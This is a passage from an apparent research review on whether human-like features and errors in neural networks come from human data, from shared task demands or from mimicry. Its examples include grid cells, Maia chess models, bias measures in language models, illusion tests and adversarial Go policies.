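A network can receive no human data and still owe a brain-like feature to its designers. *Grid cells* are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that researchers first described in rats. Each fires at many evenly spaced places as the animal moves around, and together these places form a hexagonal pattern. Grid cells might help with *path integration*, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements:

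$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t\,\Delta t,$$

where $x_t$ is the position at time $t$, $v_t$ the velocity and $\Delta t$ the time between updates. Several teams trained networks to do this on simulated walks and found units with grid-like activity. The results seemed to show that any system that learns to navigate in this way will develop grid cells.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in 2022, after rerunning published code with many designs and settings. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) summarises their finding that networks trained on path integration almost always learned the task but almost never developed grid-like activity, unless researchers had introduced it by separate means.

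An important choice is the form in which the network has to report its position. Coordinates would be enough for navigation. But many of the successful models had to predict the activity of simulated *place cells*, each of which responds to one location. Designers often gave these cells a *centre-surround* response, with excitation in the middle and inhibition around it. One way to produce this is to subtract a wide bell curve, of width $\sigma_2$, from a narrow one, of width $\sigma_1$. If both curves have the same total volume, the strength of the response to a striped pattern with spatial frequency $k$ is

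$$e^{-\sigma_1^2k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_2^2k^2/2}.$$

This is zero for a uniform pattern ($k=0$), rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is at

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(\sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2)}{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2}}.$$

With invented widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the strongest pattern repeats every $2\pi/k^* \approx 78$ centimetres. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. A single bell curve peaks at $k=0$, so it favours no particular spacing. The designer's choice of target can therefore introduce a regular spacing that the navigation task does not require.

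Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory explains why these choices matter and correctly predicts when grid cells appear. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argue that hexagonal patterns develop when a network has suitable centre-surround targets and its units cannot have negative activity. The targets favour a particular spacing, and the constraint on activity favours three sets of stripes at 60° to one another, which overlap to form a hexagonal array of spots. The constraint is reasonable because neurons cannot fire at a negative rate. They also found that their trained networks fitted recorded neural activity significantly better than hand-designed models.

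The reply explains why many of the networks failed but concedes that path integration alone is not enough. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) tested whether real brains meet the theory's conditions and concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

More recent work examines combinations of demands rather than navigation alone. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reports that an efficient code for position can produce cells with hexagonal grids without path integration, but the grids point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns them, as in animals. However, no trained network in the review had been reported to update its position using cells that respond to a combination of location and movement, as hand-built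 models do.

The dispute also shows why networks that fail to develop grid cells matter. If, hypothetically, 5% of possible settings produced grid cells by chance, a team that tried 50 independent settings would have a $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%, chance of finding at least one success. If the team published only its successes, readers might conclude that the task produces grid cells, even though most networks trained on it do not develop them.

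### Which features pass the test

The table lists the human influence that remains in each case and whether it could account for the result.

| Feature | Remaining human influence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detectors | Photographs of landscapes, and a sparseness penalty chosen to explain the visual cortex | Passes |
| Brain-like visual representations | Layered design, choice of satellite and cell images, brain recordings of everyday scenes | Passes in part, with everyday images still ahead |
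| Recognition of objects from new angles | Design of the chamber, the object and the learning rule | Passes for some learning rules, in comparison with chicks |
| Value of pieces, mobility and king safety in chess | Rules of the game, design of the network and search, human concepts and positions used for the probes | Passes |
| Grid cells | Form of the target, limits on activity, choice of which networks to report | Not from path integration alone |

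AlphaZero's chess concepts count as features that appeared without human data, even though people invented chess. If people had never noticed that an exposed king is dangerous, AlphaZero would still have lost games by exposing its own. The danger comes from the rules, and both human players and the network learned of it by playing. However, self-play does not guarantee human-like judgement throughout a game, as the weaknesses of superhuman Go programs show.

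The human-like features that appear without human data are useful to almost any system with the same kind of input and task. Because they are likely to appear either way, finding them in a network trained on human data is weak evidence that it inherited them. Preferences between equally good options varied even between runs of AlphaZero, so a match with human preferences of this kind is stronger evidence of inheritance.

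None of these experiments tested concepts such as grief, loyalty or embarrassment, and it is hard to see how a similar experiment could. A network can learn about edges from landscapes and about king safety from self-play, but it cannot learn what embarrasses people without some record of how people behave. To test such concepts, researchers would have to change the human data instead of removing it.

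## Whether networks share human errors and quirks

Scholars who compare handwritten copies of an old text use shared mistakes to work out how the copies are related. Two manuscripts with the same correct word may be unrelated, because any careful scribe could have got it right. If both omit the same line or garble a name in the same way, one scribe probably copied the other, or both copied a text that already had the mistakes. Independent scribes seldom make the same mistake because there are many ways to get a passage wrong. More generally, the rarer a shared trait is, the better it is as evidence of a common origin.

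Human-like errors in a network can be evidence of inheritance from people. A network could learn from wildlife footage that wolves howl. If it also associates howling with the full moon, it probably learned that from people, since wolves howl regardless of the moon.

But scribes also made some of the same mistakes independently. When two nearby lines end in the same word, a copyist's eye can easily jump from one to the other, so several copyists may omit the same line. People and networks can likewise make the same error because an item is hard to recognize, such as a photograph of a wolf at dusk, or because limited resources make the error sensible. If someone has five seconds to multiply two large numbers, it makes sense to round them first, and the same might be true of a network with few steps of computation.

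### Measuring shared errors

Two systems can be equally accurate and fail on completely different items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed *error consistency*, which uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

Observed agreement is the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were independent. A kappa of 0 means the systems agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. Kappa does not depend on which wrong answer each system gives, whereas tests with visual illusions look at the direction of the error, which is predictable in people.

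Suppose two systems are each 90% accurate. Their expected agreement by chance is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. If they agree on 85% of the items, kappa is $(0.85-0.82)/(1-0.82)\approx0.17$. Out of 1,000 items, each system gets 100 wrong, and they share 25 of these errors, compared with 10 expected by chance.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a simple interpretation for systems with equal accuracy. If one system copies some of the other's responses and otherwise answers independently, kappa equals the proportion it copies, which is one in six here. But the same score can arise without copying. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 items are hard, and each system independently gets a quarter of these wrong and all the rest right. Each system again makes 100 errors, and on average they share 25. Kappa therefore cannot show whether two systems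 share errors because they have a common origin or because the same items are hard for both.

Unequal accuracy also limits kappa. A system that is 60% accurate must disagree with one that is 90% accurate on at least 30% of the items. Kappa then cannot exceed 0.29, even if the weaker system repeats every error of the stronger one.

### Errors in recognising images

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard networks trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Some test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. On these images, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was no higher between people and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual cortex. The two networks scored 0.71 with each other. Both had learned human categories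 from the same photographs and labels, but they had picked up hardly any human errors because the labels are mostly correct.

Part of the gap between people and networks comes from the measure. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low scores at least partly to large differences in accuracy. In its own comparison, which used neural recordings from monkeys, networks scored 0.13 with the monkeys and 0.23 with one another, and the monkeys scored 0.22 with each other. Klein and colleagues reanalysed the published human data and found that the gap holds up, but that many of the reported differences between models are too small to be statistically reliable.

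Newer networks share more errors with people. On *LAION-C* (2025), a set of heavily distorted images, kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. The highest recent figures come from *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tested how people and models group the elements of an image. The strongest models scored 0.54–0.59 with a panel of ten people, above the average of 0.489 between pairs of individuals. But agreeing with a panel may be easier than agreeing with one erratic person, and the most typical panel member scored 0.616 with the panel. The study also shows that a model's score depends on how closely its successes and failures follow the share of people who get each item right, so a model can score well just by finding the same items hard.

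An experiment with blurred images gives better evidence about where shared errors come from. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested a network that had learned from captioned photographs. Blurring the test images raised its kappa with people from 0.28 to 0.37. The image generator Imagen had held the previous record of 0.31, and some researchers had suggested that learning to generate images made a network's errors more human-like. But Imagen also shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking the images for the network trained on captioned photographs raised its kappa to 0.35.

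People in these tests saw each image for only a fifth of a second. When an image appears so briefly, the eye and the early stages of vision remove fine detail much as a blur does. Wolff and colleagues made the network match people better by imposing this human limit on it. They did not retrain it, so the improvement cannot come from additional human data, and this part of the resemblance is convergent.

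### Maia and human chess

Chess offers a much larger record of human mistakes. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) introduced Maia, a network based on AlphaZero's design but trained to predict human moves. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million online games between players within a narrow skill range, and compared them with programs built to win.

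| Program | Basis of its play | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Human-written scoring rules and search | 33–41% |
| Leela | Self-play and search | Up to 46% |
| Maia | Human games, without search | 46–53% |

Maia was also better than Leela at predicting *blunders*, moves that sharply reduce a player's chance of winning. A separate network, trained to predict whether a player was about to blunder, was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

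Each version of Maia was best at predicting the moves of players close to the skill level it had learned from. This comparison tests for human influence because the people differ while the game and network design stay the same. Maia's errors therefore depend on whose games it learned from.

The comparison with Stockfish tests whether limited resources alone could produce the same errors. Chess websites weaken Stockfish by restricting how many moves ahead it can search. If weak players blundered only because they don't look far enough ahead, shallow searches should predict their moves better than deep ones. But every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players', and the deepest search tested gave the best predictions for players of almost all levels. People may still blunder because they compute too little, but they do not search as Stockfish does.

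Later versions of Maia predict human moves better. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) uses one network for all skill levels, with both players' ratings as input. As the rating rose, the probability the network gave to the correct move rose steadily in 27% of a sample of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original on the same test.

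*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that Maia's moves show most of the human biases the paper examined, but not people's reluctance to move pieces backwards.

### Blunders without the ignorance

A novice may blunder by missing a threat. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, asked whether Maia-2 also fails to represent the threat when it predicts a novice's move. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blundered at the lowest rating but chose the best move at higher ones. They used probes to test whether its internal activity represented 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces.

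The probes were about 96% accurate at every skill setting. Retraining only the final layer, which turns the internal activity into a choice of move, raised best-move accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8% on new positions. Strengthening relevant internal features without retraining raised accuracy to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. So the information needed for the better move was present even when the network played like a novice.

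This looks like mimicry if novices blunder because they overlook the threat. But nobody has probed the novices' brains, and some of them may notice a threat and still choose badly. Each retrained layer was also specialised for one concept and helped much less with others. The experiment shows that the network could use what it represents, but it doesn't show that the network contains an expert that chooses to play badly.

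Errors under time pressure raise a similar question. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network that also takes the players' remaining time as input. It predicted human moves better than Maia-3 by 1.3 percentage points overall and by 4.9 points when players had almost no time left. Scrambling the time information removed 4.3 of those 4.9 points. People make these errors partly because they are short of time, but the network has no such shortage and learned from the games how hurried people play.

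### Where cognitive biases come from

Language models also have *cognitive biases*, systematic departures from rational judgement that psychologists first described in people. One is anchoring. If someone asks whether you will spend more than 74% of a budget on a project, you may then choose a higher figure than you otherwise would.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated which stage of training determines such biases. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had used different sets of instructions and replies for post-training. They trained each model on both sets, three times per set, and measured 32 biases. Models trained on the same set should have had similar biases if the biases came from the instruction data, whereas each model should have kept its own pattern across both sets if they came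 from pretraining.

Pretraining mattered more than instruction data. This was measured with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models resemble their own group more than the other. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by pretrained model, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. All three scores are low, so the groups overlap a great deal, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

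However, the result does not show that the models copied the biases from people. The two pretrained models differ in design as well as in training text, and either difference could explain the result. Not all the biases are human-like, either. In the *certainty effect*, people give too much weight to a sure outcome compared with a probable one. Instruction training moved OLMo's score from 0.00 to −0.13, the opposite of the human direction, while T5's rose from 0.09 to 0.17. Models based on OLMo mostly kept the reversed bias even after training on T5's instructions. Pretraining can therefore produce a lasting bias that people do not have.

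Some human-like biases could also be efficient. A number in a question is often a hint about a reasonable answer, so a model that has learned to use such hints will be susceptible to anchoring even if it never copied an anchored judgement. Researchers could test whether a bias is copied or efficient by pretraining the same design on different sets of texts, some by more biased writers than others. Itzhak and colleagues considered varying the pretraining text but judged it too expensive.

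### Letting beliefs interfere with logic

People reason better when logic and belief agree. For example, the argument "all wolves have fur, and some animals with fur live in forests, so some wolves live in forests" sounds valid but isn't, because the furry animals that live in forests might all be squirrels. The mistake is easier to notice if "live in forests" becomes "are cats", since nobody believes that some wolves are cats. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on reasoning a *content effect*.

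Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested people and several language models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, on newly written problems. On arguments like the one above, people and models tended to accept an argument if its conclusion was believable. Problems that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models, even after the researchers controlled for believability. The models were less confident on problems that took people longer. None of these models is current, so the results are better evidence of how content effects can arise than of how well today's models reason.

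Lampinen and colleagues consider two explanations. The models may have copied faulty inferences from human text, or people and models may both rely on prior knowledge because it usually helps. A calculation with invented numbers shows how it could help. Suppose that your logical analysis of an argument is right 80% of the time, and that 90% of the arguments you meet with believable conclusions are valid. If your analysis finds such an argument invalid, the probability that it is nevertheless valid is

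$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}\approx0.69.$$

Guessing that an argument is valid because its conclusion is believable works well in daily life, but it fails in laboratory tests where researchers have made believability irrelevant to validity. A network that predicts mostly believable text could develop the same policy without copying human reasoning errors, although its beliefs about the world would still come from human writing.

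The Wason selection task gives some evidence against pure copying. Participants see cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, but many people choose D and 3, the two cards the rule mentions. People and models both did better with realistic rules, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. But the models chose the two mentioned cards less often than people did, and more often chose a card like F, to which the rule does not apply. Copying should have reproduced the common human error. The evidence is weak, though, because the models' error patterns changed somewhat with how their answers were scored.

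A quirk in how models treat dates has the same two explanations. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues asked 12 models to rate the similarity of years between 1525 and 2524. Larger models tended to rate years as more similar the further those years were from the present, roughly in line with the logarithmic way people perceive many quantities. On a logarithmic scale of distance from 2025, the gap between 2005 and 2015 is about seven times the gap between 1915 and 1925. Systems that represent years in text as numerical vectors also spaced them unevenly, so the pattern may come from what people write. But if people write more about recent years, a network also gains more by telling those years apart, and could develop the spacing for that reason.

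### Errors that language models share with one another

Shared errors can also show how models are related to one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

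Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed with each other more often. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer also gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A manuscript scholar would suspect a common source from so many shared errors. The models might share an ancestor or training data, or one might have learned from the other's outputs.

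Lower levels of agreement can arise without a common source. If independent models chose the three wrong answers to every question with probabilities of 75%, 15% and 10%, they would agree $0.75^2+0.15^2+0.10^2\approx60\%$ of the time. Tempting wrong answers may also help explain why more accurate models agreed more, even across companies and architectures, because the questions that good models still miss may be those with one especially tempting wrong answer.

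These figures do not show that the models inherited their errors from people, because the study did not compare the models' wrong answers with people's. Even if people chose the same wrong answers, researchers would still have to check whether those answers were common human misconceptions or simply the most plausible options.

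## Whether the resemblance survives unfamiliar inputs

Most comparisons between people and networks use inputs similar to the network's training inputs. A *distribution shift*, a difference between the training inputs and later ones, can separate explanations that fit ordinary inputs equally well. If the resemblance is inherited, it should last as long as the inherited organisation applies. If it is convergent, it should last where the new input poses the same problem. If it is mimicry, it should last only where the outward signs were checked during training.

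### Moral judgements after small changes of wording

In a 2023 study by Dillion and others, GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that this agreement depended on familiar wording. They changed a few words, or even one letter, in each of 30 scenarios to give it a very different meaning. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard to "shave" him instead of to "shame" him.

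Four models and 374 people in the United States rated the actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Each person saw either the original or the reworded items. According to the instructions, strange wording was not a mistake.

| | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
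| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

On average, people rated campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60, and at −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were 3.86 and 3.81. It also rated closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito almost as harshly as closing it on an elderly neighbour. Some changes did affect its ratings. When traps for stray cats became traps for rats, its rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59, but people's rose more, from −2.78 to 1.24.

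People disagreed more about the reworded items, with a typical standard deviation of about 2.2. But with roughly 187 people per version, each average rating has a standard error of only about $2.2/\sqrt{187}\approx0.16$, so noise in the human ratings explains little of the drop.

Centaur is Llama trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. It did no better than Llama here, so more human data of the usual kind did not solve the problem. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to similar wording, not similar meaning. That conclusion is too strong for Llama and Centaur, whose ratings changed about half as much as people's. None of the four models is current, so the study is better evidence of how a close match can fail than of how often it fails today.

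A milder version of the effect appears in figurative language. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and language models' ratings of 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or concerning each sentence was. Half the sentences were altered versions, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". Under the more detailed of two prompts, GPT-4's RSA score against people ranged from 0.60 to 0.85 for the ordinary sentences and from 0.45 to 0.75 for the altered ones. Model size made little difference across three Gemma models, including Gemma 4. The scores come from written ratings, so they do not show whether the models' internal representations diverged in the same way.

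### Illusions that are no longer there

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) includes a version in which one line really is much longer. Ullman also removed the illusion from nine other well-known figures, for example by replacing the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck.

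GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini reported most of the altered figures as illusions, and all or nearly all of them when the question began by calling the picture a visual illusion. They even reported illusions in some of the simple control pictures. Ullman thinks the models were matching each picture to similar ones from training, and that their human-like answers to the original illusions probably came about the same way.

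Later models have had the same trouble, for several reasons. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) changed classic illusions to reverse the correct answer, and counted a success only if a model answered both a question and its opposite correctly. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the originals and 4.5% on the changed versions. On matched pictures without the elements that cause the illusion, its score fell from 96.6% to 52.2%. The drop was about twice as large when the picture resembled a famous illusion, but GPT-5 also missed many differences when it didn't. Claude Opus 4.1 did better as the change became larger, which suggests that what it saw was competing with what it remembered. Some Qwen models seemed to struggle to see the changes at all.

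The most recent test is more favourable. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, made 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked which line was actually longer, or an equivalent question, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time and detected real differences of 10% almost perfectly. The illusory answers returned when the question was how the picture looked, and Sonnet still gave them 87–89% of the time after being told the truth.

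Watanabe also reversed the elements that cause each illusion, so that people would see the effect on the opposite side. With extended reasoning switched on, Sonnet followed the reversal. In 85% of the cases where it named a side after being told the truth, it chose the side that people would choose. It could not have done this by remembering one answer for each figure.

However, both models still reported absent effects for a few figures. One was the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Turning the notches outward removes the effect, but the models reported a triangle in 90–100% of their answers. They also reported movement or shimmering in two altered motion illusions at least 94% of the time.

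Vision-language models also rely on what is usual when they count the features of ordinary objects. In *CounterCount*, Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey (2026) asked people and 16 of these models to count features in normal pictures and in altered ones, such as a rabbit with four ears. People's accuracy was 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, while the models' average fell from 91.6% to 49.5%. When the models were wrong, they mostly gave the usual count. Their internal activity held part of the evidence for the right answer, but they made too little use of it, so they represented more than their answers showed, as Maia-2 does when it plays as a novice.

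A model that is fooled by an illusion may be making the same mistake as a person, so its failure does not always make it less human-like. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 59% for GPT-5.5 and 61% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, mainly without extended reasoning, on questions about 650 real photographs that mislead people.

### Texture, shape and the limits of convergence

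Ordinary photographs rarely force a network to choose between an object's shape and its texture, because a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat. Let $s$ be the evidence from shape and $t$ the evidence from texture, with 1 for "cat" and −1 for "elephant". Suppose that a system adds them up as

$$as + (1-a)t,$$

where $a$ is the weight it gives to shape. In ordinary photographs $s=t$, so the total is the same for every value of $a$. Now show the system a cat with an elephant's skin, so that $s=1$ and $t=-1$. The total is $2a-1$. A system with $a=0.9$ scores 0.8 and answers "cat", while one with $a=0.2$ scores −0.6 and answers "elephant".

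Both systems have learned the task equally well. Training did not constrain $a$, so converging on the task did not make them treat $a$ the same way.

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and four networks on pictures of this kind in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks 17–43%. The networks' preference for texture became known as *texture bias*.

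Later work accepts that networks and people differ, but mostly disputes calling the difference a texture bias. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the test pictures had texture in the background as well as on the object, and that people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. Smoothing away texture left ResNet-50 with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys the shapes of parts, left it with 28%, while people kept 76%. ResNet-50 therefore depended heavily on the shapes of small parts. With modern training it kept 62%, so much of the gap came from the older version's training.

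*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often disagreed about what the textures in the original pictures were. It also criticises the usual score, which is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

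Newer methods raise this score in two different ways. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance during training made networks rely less on texture and more on shape. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, the networks trained on images with text also came closest to people. Language could pass human categories on to the networks, in which case the resemblance would be inherited.

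The other route gives networks a human limitation. Infants at first see blurred, low-contrast and weakly coloured images. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated this by making the training images gradually clearer, on a schedule representing growth from birth to age 25. One version raised the share of shape answers from 34% to 70% and improved accuracy slightly, from 63% to 65%. A second reached 83% shape answers but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, and a third reached 90%. Contrast mattered far more than blur. The sequence also mattered, since the same images in a random order produced fewer shape answers.

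The third version also found shapes hidden in the layout of a scene 36% of the time, compared with 9% for a standard network and 15% for GPT-4o. This test does not use the disputed pictures, so it is separate evidence that the networks had learned to use overall shape. The networks received the same labels as before, so the added likeness came from a shared limit on what they could see. Both human language and human-like development can therefore produce a preference for shape, and its origin can't be inferred from the preference alone.

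### Images that only a network recognises

A network may also ignore differences that matter a great deal to people. *Metamers* are stimuli that differ physically but look the same, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created the equivalent for networks. They started with random noise $x'$ and adjusted it to reduce

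$$\frac{\lVert f_\ell(x')-f_\ell(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_\ell(x)\rVert},$$

where $x$ is a natural image and $f_\ell$ is the network's activity at layer $\ell$. Once the activity matches at that layer, it also matches at every later one, and the network gives both images the same label. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise the new image too.

Metamers from the early layers looked like the original images, but those from the last layers often looked like noise, and people asked to sort them into 16 categories did little better than chance. This happened in all ten standard vision networks that the researchers tested first, and networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results. Networks trained without labels failed in the same way, and making a network less reliant on texture did not make its metamers easier to recognise.

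*Adversarial training* teaches a network to label images correctly despite tiny changes, usually invisible to people, that are designed to make it give the wrong label. People recognised metamers from networks trained this way more often, but still much less often than natural images.

How well people recognised a network's metamers did not reliably track how well the network predicted brain activity. A network can therefore have a good encoding score on natural images and still respond to noise as it would to a dog, because the score reflects only the images tested.

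Other networks usually could not recognise the metamers that people found unrecognisable. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. Similarly, language models agree on broad similarities between sentences but differ on finer ones. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) reasoned that an image matched to several networks at once should keep what the task requires and lose each network's peculiarities. For groups of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, even the late-layer metamers became recognisable.

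Groups of *transformers*, a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image from the start, did not produce recognisable metamers. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that were still hard to identify. The study used other networks, not people, to identify the images, although Feather and colleagues had found that networks' success at this closely follows people's. The results suggest that convolutional networks share a recognisable core because of their task. The transformer results show that design also affects what a network ignores.

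### How amateurs can beat superhuman Go programs

Go programs provide a test without human examples. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group by surrounding it completely. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to find KataGo's weaknesses. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. Its main strategy was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the ring. Human players could learn the strategy, and one of the researchers, a strong amateur, used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

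A competent human player would normally notice that such a large group was in danger. The position also poses the same problem as any other in which a group might be captured, so on a simple reading of the convergence view, KataGo should have noticed too. The difficulty is that self-play corrects mistakes only in positions that the program reaches. If a mistake costs an amount $\ell(x)$ in position $x$, its average cost in training is

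$$\sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\,\ell(x).$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that these rings arise in one game in 100,000 and that KataGo always loses when they do. Correcting the mistake would raise its success rate in self-play by 0.001 percentage points. Against an opponent who can produce a ring in nine games out of ten, KataGo would lose 90% of games because of the same mistake.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for KataGo: training against positions that people had constructed to illustrate the attack, training repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The programs had learned to deal with particular rings without learning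 the general danger, even though Go has fixed rules and the researchers knew what kind of attack to expect.

### Whether more human-like representations help

If unfamiliar inputs expose differences between networks and people, making a network's representations more like people's might make it more reliable. In *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied how well networks learn a new category from a few examples. Their theory predicts a U-shaped relation, in which networks very similar to people or very different from them do better than those in between. They found this pattern across 491 vision models.

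A simple case shows how a U-shape can arise. Suppose that people answer questions such as "Is a wolf more like a dog or a truck?" and that a network's own representation gives the same answer with probability $p$. If both answers are equally common, the information in bits that a human answer carries about the network's own answer is

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 0.53 when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1, and zero when $p=0.5$. Moderate similarity can therefore be worse than systematic difference, because a network that nearly always disagrees with people can learn from their answers by reversing them, while one that agrees half the time learns nothing from them.

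Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that the most human-like models were more robust to distribution shifts and to natural photographs that tend to confuse networks. They conclude that likeness to people is often sufficient for good generalisation but not necessary. The comparison used existing models, which differ in many other ways, so it cannot show that the likeness caused the robustness.

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, changed the representations directly, using a method called AligNet. They first adjusted a "teacher" network to match people's odd-one-out choices. They then used the teacher to generate similarity judgements for a much larger set of pictures, and trained other vision networks to reproduce the structure of those judgements. The resulting networks matched people better on several kinds of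 similarity judgement, including broad distinctions such as animals versus vehicles. These networks also learned better from few examples and were more robust to distribution shifts.

These gains are good evidence that structure inherited from human judgements can be useful for other tasks. If the networks had learned only to imitate answers about particular pictures, we would expect little improvement elsewhere. But people also chose the categories in those tasks, so a network that groups things as people do has an advantage. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite images more on texture, so a human preference for shape might not help either kind of network.

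A network can also become more human-like in one respect but not in another. In Feather and colleagues' comparison, the networks that performed best on distorted or unusual images did not have more recognisable metamers.

### Which origins the failures fit

| Failure | Mimicry | Inheritance | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral ratings that follow familiar wording | Fits well | Fits if only broad categories came across | Fits poorly, since the ratings depend on human opinion |
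| Reports of illusions that are absent | Fits well | Fits poorly, since the human effect disappears with its cause | Fits poorly |
| Usual counts for unusual objects | Fits | Fits if people's expectations came across | Fits, since most rabbits do have two ears |
| Reliance on small pieces of shape or on texture | Fits, if the network matched human labels in another way | Fits poorly | Fits, since training rarely separated the cues |
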